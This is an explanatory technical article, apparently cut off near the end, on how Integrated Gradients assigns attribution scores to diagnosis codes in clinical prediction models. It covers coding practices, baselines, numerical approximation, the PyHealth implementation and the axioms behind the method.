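# Integrated Gradients for diagnosis codes in clinical deep learning: how the scores are computed and how far they can be trusted

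## Diagnosis codes, clinical prediction models and feature attribution

Integrated Gradients, introduced in 2017, divides a neural network's prediction among its inputs. Medical researchers apply it to networks that predict disease, death or readmission from electronic health records (EHRs), the dated and coded files that hospitals and clinics keep on their patients. For one patient and one prediction, the method gives each diagnosis code in the record a score, which is positive if the code raised the predicted risk and negative if it lowered it. The meaning of a score depends on what a diagnosis code records and how the network receives codes as input.

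### Diagnosis codes

A diagnosis code is a label from a fixed list, usually some version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization publishes. The United States has its own expanded version, ICD-10-CM. Two federal agencies, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), maintain it and set the rules for its use.

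The list is a tree. Chapter 2 covers tumours, and Medcode, an online code browser, places cancer of the pancreas there, in the block C15–C26. The three-character category C25 covers every malignant tumour of the pancreas. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *ICD-Code C25* lists eight subdivisions by site: C25.0 is the head of the pancreas, C25.1 the body, C25.2 the tail, and so on to C25.9, for cases where the site is unspecified. CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) require American coders to use the most specific level, so C25 alone is not valid on a claim. Researchers often merge the subdivisions back into C25 before they train a model, because the model has more examples to learn from for one common category than for each of eight rare codes. C25 then gets a single attribution score, whereas unmerged subdivisions get up to eight.

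The American list of diagnosis codes, ICD-10-CM, has 74,879 codes from October 2026, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide* (2027), but any one patient has very few of them. *PyHealth 2.0* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,006,884 diagnosis codes over 454,324 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, or about 11 per admission. Patients in a cohort from the same database averaged 2.3 admissions each, based on totals in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which makes roughly 26 codes per patient, including repeats.

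### What a code records

Hospitals assign diagnosis codes largely to get paid. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a 2025 tutorial for people who build prediction models, coders usually enter diagnoses for reimbursement after discharge, without noting when a physician reached each one. They sometimes leave conditions out (undercoding) or pick a more serious code than the case warrants (upcoding). An emergency visit may produce only a code for the presenting complaint, while a full admission also adds codes for chronic diseases unrelated to the reason for the stay.

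The rules for coding uncertain diagnoses differ between inpatient and outpatient care. If a physician discharges an inpatient with "suspected" pancreatic cancer, the coder enters the cancer as if it were confirmed. CMS and NCHS make a few exceptions, such as HIV, where coders may enter only confirmed cases. In an outpatient clinic, the coder must not enter the suspected cancer and records the symptom or abnormal test instead. German outpatient clinics add a letter to every code to show how certain the diagnosis is. According to the Federal Ministry of Health, the letter A marks a diagnosis that the physician has excluded. If a researcher removes the letters while cleaning the data, a patient whose physician excluded pancreatic cancer will appear to have it.

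A missing diagnosis code is weak evidence that a patient does not have the condition. In *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024) compared codes with laboratory results for seven conditions that a blood test can define, among them anaemia, low sodium and acute kidney injury. Their data came from a children's hospital in Toronto and from Stanford's hospitals for children and adults. Codes had a mean specificity of 0.984, so admissions without the abnormal result seldom had the code. Mean sensitivity was 0.203, which means that on average about four in five admissions with the abnormal result had no code for it.

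The two children's hospitals also coded very differently. By a common threshold, potassium was at least mildly raised in 5.7% of admissions in Toronto and 7.5% at Stanford. Coders recorded the condition in 38 of 59,298 admissions in Toronto and 353 of 24,639 at Stanford, and the odds of a code were about 18 times as high at Stanford after adjustment for age group. A network trained at one hospital would learn something about the potassium code that does not hold at the other. The sensitivity figure probably does not apply to a diagnosis like pancreatic cancer, since several of the conditions Guo and colleagues chose can be mild and pass without treatment.

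The presence of a code also depends on whether someone looked for the condition. Sicker people have fuller records, which *Healthcare utilization is a collider* treats as a general hazard in reusing health records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured this pattern in 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients with severe disease (class 4 on the anaesthetists' scale of physical status) had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients (class 1). More tests and visits give doctors more occasions to record a diagnosis, even a trivial one. A code for a minor skin condition may therefore be associated with a higher risk of cancer only because the patient was seeing doctors often, perhaps about early symptoms of the cancer.

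### How a model takes in codes

The simplest input is a multi-hot vector, which has one entry for every possible code, set to 1 if the patient has the code and 0 if not. With the full American list, a patient with 26 different codes becomes a row of 74,879 numbers, 26 of them ones. Logistic regression and tree-based models work well with such rows, and neural networks can take them too. But the row doesn't record dates, order or repeats. It also ignores the code hierarchy, so the codes for cancer of the head of the pancreas and cancer of the body of the pancreas are as far apart as those for pancreatic cancer and a sprained jaw.

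Most deep-learning work keeps the sequence instead. Each recorded event, such as one diagnosis code on one date, becomes a token, which the network maps to an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts from arbitrary starting values. Codes that appear in similar histories tend to end up with similar embeddings, so the network can recover some of the relationships between diseases that the multi-hot vector discards.

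*Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) describes BERT-LER, a large recent model whose vocabulary includes 65,231 ICD-10-CM codes as well as drugs, laboratory tests, procedures and demographic data. The model receives each token with the number of days since the first event in the window. Each patient's input is limited to 512 tokens or five years, and the software drops the oldest events from longer records. Codes that were absent from the training data carry no information for the model, which matters because the ICD-10-CM list changes every October.

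Most of these models are recurrent networks or transformers. A recurrent network processes the visits in order. After each visit, it updates a list of numbers, called its hidden state, using the old state and the new visit's embedding. It then computes the risk from the hidden state, often using only the last one. A transformer processes all the tokens together. In each of several layers, it calculates how much weight each token should give every other token and mixes their numbers accordingly, so what it computes for a jaundice code can depend on a weight-loss code from two months before. *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes* (Hama et al., 2025) reviewed 84 studies and found recurrent networks in 47 and transformers in 22. Its search ended in May 2023, and the share of transformers has presumably grown since.

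The form of the input determines what gets a score. A multi-hot vector yields one score per code, while a sequence yields one per token, so a patient with the same code on three dates gets three scores for it. Each token's score is a sum over the numbers in its embedding. Several tokens can also represent the same treatment. In the asthma data that Du and colleagues used, the inhaler drug albuterol appears under multiple prescribing and pharmacy codes, and they advise reading those scores together.

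### Gradients and attributions

A gradient measures how fast the model's output changes when one input number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Suppose a network gives a patient a 10% risk of pancreatic cancer, and the gradient for the input that holds the jaundice code is 0.3. Raising that input by 0.01 would raise the risk by about 0.003, to 10.3%. Software that trains neural networks routinely calculates gradients, so they are easy to obtain.

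Gradients are awkward to interpret for diagnosis codes because a code is either absent (0) or present (1) and cannot change by a small amount. The gradient gives the slope of the model's output at the patient's own record, but readers usually want to know how much a code such as jaundice contributed in going from 0 to 1. The two can differ a great deal when the function is curved. Embeddings do not remove the problem, because a slightly altered embedding usually does not correspond to any code on the list.

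An attribution is a signed score for how much an input contributed to one prediction, relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) traces the gradient-based methods from the saliency map, an early method that takes the absolute value of each gradient and so cannot distinguish a code that raises the risk from one that lowers it. A later method keeps the sign and multiplies the gradient by the input. In a multi-hot vector, absent codes are entered as 0, so this method gives them all a score of zero, even if the network treats their absence as informative. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from the baseline to the patient's record. Other methods delete or mask inputs and measure how the output changes, or use a transformer's attention weights as the scores.

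### What a list of important codes can mean

Researchers usually publish attributions as a ranked list of codes, often with scores averaged over many patients. Readers may take the list to show what the model used, what predicts the disease, or what causes it.

Integrated Gradients might place jaundice near the top of the list for a pancreatic cancer model. If the method works, the model used the jaundice code, but the score does not show that jaundice predicts the cancer in patients. Jaundice does predict the cancer, because a tumour in the head of the pancreas can block the bile duct, but the tumour causes the jaundice. Smoking does cause pancreatic cancer, yet its code could score near zero, either because clinics record it badly or because the network gets the same information from a code for chronic lung disease. A low score therefore does not show that a condition is harmless. Du and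 colleagues ask readers to treat their own scores as predictive associations, not causal effects, and add that Integrated Gradients can spread importance across correlated tokens.

The mortality models of Ramadan and colleagues show how much the three answers can differ. They trained three standard models, none of them a neural network, to predict death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same admission. The data covered 422,534 admissions, of which 2.0% ended in death. The models reached areas under the curve of 0.971 to 0.976, which is close to perfect, since the area under the curve is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived. Do-not-resuscitate status and an encounter for palliative care were among the codes that the two tree-based models relied on most. These codes are associated with death but do not cause it, and they are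 no use for prediction at the bedside because the hospital finalises them only after discharge. This fault is common. Of 92 published studies that predicted an outcome within the same admission in MIMIC data, 37 used that admission's codes as inputs.

Superficial injury to the cornea, a scratched eye, was a stranger entry in the list, ranking 17th in importance for one of the models. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff record such a minor complaint when the patient is otherwise stable, so the code signals low risk. They did not test this explanation, but it illustrates how a model could use an artefact of record-keeping.

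Researchers judge attributions by their faithfulness, which is how well they reflect what the model computes, and their plausibility, which is how well they agree with what medical experts expect. An attribution can have one without the other. If the model does lower a patient's risk because of the scratched-eye code, an attribution that gives the code a large negative score is faithful, but a physician will find it absurd. If the model relied on the do-not-resuscitate code for another patient, but the attribution ranked septic shock and respiratory failure highest, a physician would find the attribution plausible even though it was unfaithful. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jin and colleagues argue that any simple explanation of a complex model is bound to be unfaithful to it, but this doesn't settle how unfaithful a particular explanation is.

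Developers, epidemiologists and clinicians need different things from attributions. Developers want to find faults in the model, so an implausible list can be the most valuable kind if it is faithful. For example, when a do-not-resuscitate code ranks first, they know to check what information was available at the time of prediction. Epidemiologists hope to find risk factors that nobody has thought to study. They need a faithful attribution and a model that has learned something true about patients rather than about billing, and even then the result is a hypothesis for a separate study of causes. Clinicians must decide whether to accept a prediction for one patient. They can compare the scores with what they know of the case, but they cannot independently check how the model works, so a plausible but unfaithful list gives them a reason to trust a prediction they should have questioned.

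## How Integrated Gradients scores a diagnosis code

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to fix a fault in plain gradients. A gradient is zero wherever the model's output has levelled off, even if the input is the only reason the output is high. Their example is a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 therefore raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0, and multiplying it by the input still gives 0.

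Clinical models level off in the same way because most of them end in a sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into a probability p. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a risk of 50% but only about 0.01 at a risk of 99%. For a patient at 99% risk, every code in the record therefore tends to have a small gradient, including the codes that produced the high risk.

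Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the whole path from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in the input. In the 2017 example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the average is 0.5. The input changes by 2, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

### The formula

For the i-th number in the input, the score is

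IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

F is the model's output, for example the predicted probability of pancreatic cancer. The patient's record, written as a list of numbers, is x, and the baseline x′ is a list of the same length. The fraction α runs from 0 to 1, and x′ + α(x − x′) is the point that far along the straight line from the baseline to the record. ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient of F with respect to the i-th number at that point. Because α covers an interval of length 1, the integral is the average gradient along the path. The score for the i-th number is that average times xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between its values in the record and the baseline.

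The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, which follows from the chain rule. When the inputs move a short distance along the path, the output changes by the sum of each input's gradient times its own movement. Adding these small changes along the whole path gives the total change in the output, and each input's score is its part of that total. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the scores divide up the prediction itself and the reader can ignore the baseline.

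Software can't solve the integral exactly for an ordinary network, so it adds up gradients at m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

This right-hand sum includes the patient's record (k = m) but not the baseline (k = 0). Each point requires one run of the model and one gradient calculation, which gives the gradients for all inputs together. Du and colleagues chose the method for BERT-LER mainly for this reason. Integrated Gradients needs the same number of runs for 20 codes as for 500, although each run takes longer on a long record. Methods that delete one token at a time need more runs as the record gets longer.

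### From codes to embeddings

The formula needs points between the baseline and the record, but there are no points between diagnosis codes such as E11 (type 2 diabetes) and R10 (abdominal pain). The software represents each code by its row number in a table of embeddings, but the order of the rows is arbitrary, so values between row numbers have no clinical meaning. The documentation of PyHealth, an open-source toolkit for clinical deep learning, gives an example in which type 2 diabetes is in row 245 and padding, the filler that brings short records up to a common length, is in row 0. A quarter of the way from padding to diabetes is row 61.25, which does not exist, so the lookup fails. Even a whole-numbered row between them, such as row 122, could hold any code.

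Researchers therefore look up the embeddings first and draw the path between those. If the baseline is a vector of zeros, a code with the embedding (0.5, 0.5) passes through (0.25, 0.25) at the halfway point. The rest of the network accepts any vector, so it returns an output and a gradient there. But that point is an off-data input, unlike any record the model saw in training. All the codes in the record move together, so at the halfway point every code's embedding is half its original value.

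The all-zero vector is not a valid input, but Sundararajan and colleagues found that it works well as a baseline for text. They attribute this to training, which tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so that zero represents a complete lack of importance. It is less clear whether this holds for diagnosis codes. A rare code may have an embedding with a small norm, or one close to its random starting value, because the model saw few examples of it.

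With embeddings, the formula produces one score for each dimension. A single dimension has no nameable meaning, so researchers add up the scores across dimensions to get one score for the token. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), which compares attribution methods for text classifiers, writes this sum as the dot product of the averaged gradient and the difference between the embedding and the baseline.

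Summing the scores across the embedding's dimensions is justified because, with an all-zero baseline, the sum equals the score that Integrated Gradients would give the code itself. The code can be represented as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that code's place and 0 everywhere else, and looking up its embedding is the same as multiplying this vector by the embedding table. Replacing the 1 with 0.5 gives half the embedding, so raising the code's entry from 0 to 1 follows the same path as going from the zero baseline to the embedding. By the chain rule, the gradient for that entry is the sum of each embedding value times the gradient for its dimension. Averaging this gradient along the path gives the summed score. The argument holds when the scored vector comes straight from the table, before the network adds anything to it or mixes it with other tokens.

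### A patient with three codes

Suppose a model has two-dimensional embeddings and a patient has three codes: diabetes (0.5, 0.5), abdominal pain (1.5, 0.5) and cataract (0.5, −0.5). The model adds up all six numbers to get u and returns sigmoid(u − 4) as the risk. For this patient, u is 3, so the risk is sigmoid(−1), or 0.269. With an all-zero baseline, u is 0 and the risk is sigmoid(−4), or 0.018. The scores must add up to the difference, 0.251.

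Every embedding entry enters u in the same way, so all six have the same gradient, p(1 − p), at any point on the path. This gradient rises from 0.018 at the baseline to 0.197 at the record, with an average of 0.0837. Multiplying each entry by that average gives its score.

| Code | Embedding | First dimension | Second dimension | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.084 |
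| Abdominal pain | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.042 | 0.167 |
| Cataract | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.042 | −0.042 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.251 |

Cataract's two dimensions cancel. This is the right answer, because taking cataract out of the record leaves u and the risk unchanged.

Some software combines the scores across dimensions by taking the length of the score vector instead of the sum. The lengths here are 0.059 for diabetes, 0.132 for abdominal pain and 0.059 for cataract, so cataract, which has no effect on the risk, ties with diabetes. Lengths also break completeness. For a patient whose only code is cataract, the risk stays at 0.018, so the scores should total zero, but the length is 0.012. The three lengths above total 0.2506, very close to the true 0.2510, only by coincidence. A length also can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a code raised or lowered the risk.

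The plain gradient does badly on this patient for a different reason. The gradient at the record is 0.197, and multiplying it by the embeddings gives 0.197 for diabetes and 0.393 for abdominal pain. These scores add up to 0.590, more than double the actual rise, because the sigmoid is much steeper at the record than along the path from the baseline.

Diabetes's score of 0.084 is its share of the total rise in risk. A clinician who read it as the effect of removing the diagnosis would underestimate that effect by almost half, because deleting the code lowers the risk from 0.269 to 0.119, a fall of 0.150. Adding diabetes to an empty record raises the risk from 0.018 to 0.047, a rise of only 0.029. The effect of a code depends on which others are present. Integrated Gradients moves all the codes at once and gives a score between these two figures.

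Repeated codes raise a similar problem, since each occurrence has its own score and the code's share of the prediction is the sum of those scores. *BiPETE* (Lee, Haedo-Cruz and colleagues, 2025) applied Integrated Gradients to a transformer that predicts alcohol and substance use disorders in patients with depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, and averaged the scores of a repeated code within each patient. Averaging stops a code from ranking high merely because clinics record it at every visit, but the averaged scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

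### How many steps

The sum is an approximation, and it can be inaccurate with few steps. With 3 steps, the right-hand sum evaluates the example at u = 1, 2 and 3 and gives a total of about 0.347, which is 38% above the true 0.251. With 50 steps the total is 0.256, about 2% too high. The sum is too high because the gradient rises along the path and each step uses the value at its upper end. The error doesn't change the ranking here, because every entry in this model has the same gradient and all the scores are off by the same factor. In a real network the gradients differ between codes, so a coarse sum can also rank them in the wrong order.

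Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. The example needs 22 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to compare the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′) and add steps if the two disagree.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, prove that the gap between the scores' sum and the change in the output is exactly the numerical error in the total. Errors in individual scores can still cancel out. If one score is 0.02 too high and another is 0.02 too low, they add nothing to the gap. A small gap therefore does not guarantee that each code's score is accurate, although a large one shows that some scores are inaccurate.

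A fixed number of steps can leave a large gap for some inputs. In *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) measured the gap for 100 news articles that a transformer had sorted by topic. The gap was within 5% for more than 60 articles by 100 steps, and for 98 by 1,000. But an article's gap could grow again with more steps, and a few articles had gaps above 700% even with 5,000. These percentages are the gap divided by the change in the output, so the same gap gives a higher percentage when the output hardly changed.

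The cause was that the gradient was close to zero along most of the path and large in one or two narrow stretches, which evenly spaced points may miss entirely. For one article, 270 steps missed a spike that 870 steps caught. The resulting errors fell mainly on a few words, which is worse for a ranked list than a small error in every score. Makino and colleagues recommend increasing the number of steps separately for each input until the gap is small enough.

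The rule for placing the points also matters. Captum, the open-source attribution library that Du and colleagues built on, uses 50 points by default for Integrated Gradients and places them by the Gauss–Legendre rule, which spaces and weights the points to integrate smooth curves very accurately. On the three-code patient, this rule gives 0.251 with only 3 points. Makino and colleagues, however, got consistently better results from a plain sum, presumably because their gradients were far from smooth. Captum reports the completeness gap on request.

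Larger models appear to need more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried 100 to 1,500 steps on large language models and settled on 500 for three of them and 1,000 for a fourth. Clinical networks are usually far smaller. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 50 steps for every patient and model in its MIMIC-IV benchmark. That is within the range from 2017, but the evidence from text suggests that 50 steps will be too few for some patients. Checking the gap for each patient takes two extra runs of the model.

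The network can also be designed to remove the numerical error. Feng and colleagues built a graph network entirely out of polynomials, for which the Gauss–Legendre rule is exact with a known number of points (eight for their network with four blocks). On the same networks, ordinary Integrated Gradients with many steps did almost exactly as well in their tests of the explanations, so the gain was in speed and in knowing that the integral is exact. The design excludes standard components such as ReLU, and they tested it on graphs such as molecules, not on health records.

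### Choices that change the scores

Two studies can apply Integrated Gradients to the same model and patient and report different scores. One reason is that F can be either the probability or the logit, the number that goes into the sigmoid. In the example, the logit is u − 4, which rises from −4 to −1. Its gradient with respect to u is 1 everywhere, so the scores are 1 for diabetes, 2 for abdominal pain and 0 for cataract, and they total 3. These scores are changes in log-odds, so a score of 1 means the odds are multiplied by about 2.7, not that risk rises by one percentage point.

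In this example, the codes' scores have the same proportions for the logit and the probability, but this isn't generally true. In a model with one output, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit times p(1 − p). Scores for the probability therefore give more weight to the parts of the path where the risk is neither very low nor very high. For the patient with three codes, a point at the end of the path counts 11 times as much as a point at the start. A code that affects the logit mainly near the baseline will rank lower when the researcher explains the probability.

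In language models, the choice between explaining the logit and explaining the probability has a large effect on rankings. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compared the rankings of input words for the logit and the probability of the same output word and found a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean identical order. The difference may well be smaller in clinical models, because a model that predicts one disease has a single logit, while the probability of a word depends on the logits of the entire vocabulary.

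Researchers disagree about whether to use the probability or the logit as the output. Sundararajan and colleagues defined F as a number between 0 and 1. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the probability, and its test scores got worse in all nine image settings when the logit replaced it. Feng and colleagues need the logit because the function that converts logits to probabilities is not a polynomial. Probabilities are more familiar to clinical readers, but the logit may be more informative for patients at very high or very low risk, whose probability barely changes over much of the path.

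The choice of embedding layer matters when a network builds each token's vector from several parts. In BERT-LER, the vector is the sum of an embedding for the code and an embedding for the range of the laboratory result. Du and colleagues score the combined vector, so a potassium test gets one score for the test and its value together. Diagnosis codes have no laboratory value, so the model gives them all the same "no value" embedding, which contributes to their scores unless it is zero. Other transformers add an embedding for the position or date, and scoring their combined vector mixes the effect of a diagnosis with the effect of when it happened. In later layers, each token's vector also contains information from other tokens, so its score no longer reflects that token's code alone.

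Researchers must also decide whether time and position change along the path. Lee and colleagues replace every diagnosis, drug and test code with padding in the baseline but keep the order of the visits and the number of days since each one. Captum supports this by letting the user pass time and position to the model separately, so that they stay constant and get no score.

Holding visit dates fixed makes the codes easier to compare, but the baseline then represents a patient who came to the clinic on the same dates and had no diagnosis codes recorded. A model may learn that sicker people have fuller records, so that frequent visits alone raise the predicted risk. In that case, the effect is already included in the baseline's output, so no code gets credit for it and the scores don't show that the model uses visit frequency.

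By default, Captum multiplies the averaged gradients by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Users can switch this off and keep only the averaged gradients, which changes the scores considerably. For the three-code patient, all three codes would then score 0.167, including cataract, and the total would no longer match the change in risk.

### Codes that are not in the record

With an all-zero baseline, a code that the patient does not have scores exactly zero in a multi-hot vector, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero whatever the gradient. The same is true of the older method that multiplies the gradient by the input. A sequence model has no token for an absent code, so the code gets no score.

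The model may still rely on a code's absence. Suppose the example model also knows a code for a routine check-up, with the embedding (−0.5, −0.5). Adding a check-up to the patient's record would lower the predicted risk from 0.269 to 0.119, a difference of 15 percentage points. The scores don't show this effect, because the baseline has no check-up either and the method only divides up what differs between the record and the baseline. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) describes the same problem for Shapley values, another way of dividing a prediction among its inputs, when features record presence or absence.

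*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces the problem to an ambiguous baseline value, which represents both a real input of zero and missing information. Undercoding makes a zero in a health record even more ambiguous. The problem is widespread because many implementations use zero as the default baseline, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). A baseline that includes the check-up code would give its absence a score, but someone would have to decide which codes a reference patient should have.

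A simpler remedy is to look at other patients. *What is Missing?* (2026) proposes this for image models, computing attributions for inputs that contain a feature to find out whether the model relies on its absence. In the example, a patient who has had the check-up gets scores of 0.051 for diabetes, 0.101 for abdominal pain and −0.051 for the check-up, and the negative score reveals the effect. A list of only the highest positive scores would still leave out the check-up.

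### The PyHealth implementation

PyHealth has its own version of Integrated Gradients. Wu and colleagues explain that general libraries such as Captum typically require users to reach into a model's layers or reformat its inputs, so they wrote the attribution methods directly into the toolkit. Its PyHealth source code settles several of the choices above for the user, as follows:

1. It notes which positions in the record hold real entries and which are padding.
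2. It selects the logit to explain. A model that predicts one disease has only one. With several classes, the software takes the one with the highest logit unless the user names another.
3. It builds the baseline by replacing every code with the "unknown" token in row 1 of the table. Continuous inputs, such as laboratory values, are set to 0.01.
4. It looks up the embeddings of the record and the baseline and draws a straight path between them.
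5. It calculates gradients at 51 points for the default 50 steps, including both ends of the path, and averages them.
6. It multiplies the average by the embedding minus the baseline and adds up the dimensions, which leaves one score per code.

The positions from the first step and any times stored with the codes stay fixed along the path, so the baseline is a record of the same length and timing in which every code is unknown. Including both ends of the path makes the total slightly more accurate than the right-hand sum in the example. If PyHealth were used to explain the probability in that example, 50 steps would give 0.252 instead of 0.256.

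Using the unknown token as the baseline changes the scores. Suppose its embedding in the example is (0.25, 0.25). Each unknown code then adds 0.5 to u, and the baseline's logit is −2.5 instead of −4. The scores become 0.5 for diabetes, 1.5 for abdominal pain and −0.5 for cataract. Cataract scored zero before and now appears to lower the risk, though the model and the patient are the same, because it is now compared with an unknown diagnosis instead of no diagnosis. A code that the software maps to the unknown token, such as one newer than the training data, always scores zero because it is identical to its baseline.

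The unknown token's embedding is worth checking because the model may never see that token during training if every code in the training data has its own embedding. The unknown token's embedding may then be little more than its random starting values. The scores would still satisfy completeness, but they would be measured relative to an arbitrary point.

A comment in one of the documentation's examples calls the default a zero baseline, but the parameter description and the code use the unknown token. If users supply their own baseline of zeros, the software treats the zeros as row numbers and looks up the embedding for padding, which is a zero vector only if the model's embedding layer keeps it at zero.

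PyHealth returns the scores without the completeness gap, so users have to calculate it themselves by comparing the sum of the scores with the difference between the two logits. The difference between the two probabilities will usually not match the sum, however many steps they use.

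## Mathematical results: what the axioms guarantee and what they leave open

Completeness is easy to check but is a weak guarantee on its own, because a program that gave the whole change in risk to the first code in the record and zero to the rest would also satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore justified Integrated Gradients with a longer list of axioms, properties that they thought every attribution should have. They used axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty attribution from a faulty model or from the side effects of altering the input. For example, if the output drops after a researcher deletes the highest-scored inputs, the reason may only be that the altered input is unlike anything in the network's training data.

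### The six axioms

The axioms are easiest to state for a model that takes a multi-hot vector, with the empty record (all zeros) as the baseline:

- Sensitivity: if a patient has only one code, and the model's output for that patient differs from its output for the empty record, the code's score is not zero.
- Dummy: if the model's output never depends on a code, the code scores zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input give the same scores, however differently their developers built them.
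- Linearity: if a hospital averages the outputs of two models, each code's score for the average is the average of its two scores. The same goes for any weighted sum of models.
- Completeness: the scores add up to the output for the patient minus the output for the baseline.
- Symmetry: if swapping the values of two codes never changes the output, a patient who has both codes gets the same score for each.

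Integrated Gradients satisfies all six axioms. The plain gradient violates sensitivity wherever the output has levelled off. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two older methods that pass the output back through the network one layer at a time, violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that compute the same function from different arrangements of ReLUs, and both methods scored the inputs differently in the two networks. Such differences would be a nuisance in clinical work. A developer can double every embedding and halve the weights that the next layer applies to it without changing any patient's predicted risk, so the scores should not change either.

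Linearity holds only for the output on which the scores are computed. If a hospital averages two models' predicted probabilities, the scores for the combined probability are the average of the two models' scores, but this generally does not hold for scores computed on the logits.

None of the six axioms covers what would happen if a code were missing from a record with several codes. Sensitivity comes closest, but it applies only when the record and the baseline differ in a single code, which is rare when patients have 26 codes.

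### Cost sharing in economics

The axioms come from an old problem in economics. Several departments share a computer system, and an accountant has to divide a bill that depends on how much each department uses. Completeness requires the shares to add up to F(x), where x lists the departments' demands and F(x) is the total cost. The dummy axiom says that a department should pay nothing if its demand has no effect on the cost.

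Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1974. They imagined all the demands growing together from zero to their actual levels. At each moment, every department pays for the growth in its own demand at the current marginal cost, and its share is the sum of these payments. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states this rule for a general starting point, and the formula is the same as for Integrated Gradients. The baseline replaces zero demand, and the model's output replaces the cost.

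### The uniqueness claim and its correction

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in two steps that their method is the only one of its kind that satisfies the axioms. First, citing Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem on cost sharing, they stated that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. Path methods go from the baseline to the record along some path, straight or not, and credit each input with its gradient times its movement. In the second step, they argued that the straight line is the only single path that also satisfies symmetry.

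*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the first step fails. Friedman assumed that costs never fall when demand rises, that zero demand costs nothing and that no one's share is negative. Neural networks break these assumptions. For example, a code for a routine check-up can lower the predicted risk, in which case its score should be negative. But allowing negative scores also allows methods that Friedman's assumptions had excluded.

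A path that doubles back shows the problem. Suppose a model's output is x₁x₂, so it returns 1 for a patient with both codes and 0 for everyone else. The path starts from the empty record, adds the first code, adds the second, removes the first, removes the second, and then adds the first and the second again. The output rises by 1 both times the second code is added, because the first is already present. It falls by 1 when the first code is removed while the second is present, and no other step changes it. The first code therefore scores −1 and the second scores 2, which gives the correct total of 1. This method satisfies implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, yet it gives a negative score to a code that can only raise the output.

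Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. This axiom requires that no score be negative if the output never falls when any input moves from its baseline value towards the patient's value. The only methods that satisfy it along with completeness, linearity and dummy are monotone path methods, in which no input reverses direction along the path, and averages of them. The result covers smooth functions. For networks with ReLUs, it also requires that essentially none of each path lies at points where the gradient jumps.

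The second step also had a gap. In 2021, Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas found paths other than the straight line that preserve symmetry. The axiom only constrains pairs of inputs that have the same baseline value and the same value in the record, so a path can follow the straight line for those pairs and bend for the rest. In a multi-hot vector with an all-zero baseline, every recorded code goes from 0 to 1, so these paths coincide with the straight line. The gap is therefore harmless for multi-hot vectors, but it matters for embeddings, whose entries differ.

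In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2025, first released in 2023), Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed this gap with an axiom called affine scale invariance. Under this axiom, converting a patient's temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves the scores unchanged, provided the developer adjusts the model to match. Integrated Gradients is the only monotone path method that satisfies both this axiom and symmetry.

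The same paper gives three other sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies, this time among all methods that use a baseline. Each set has its own distinctive axiom:

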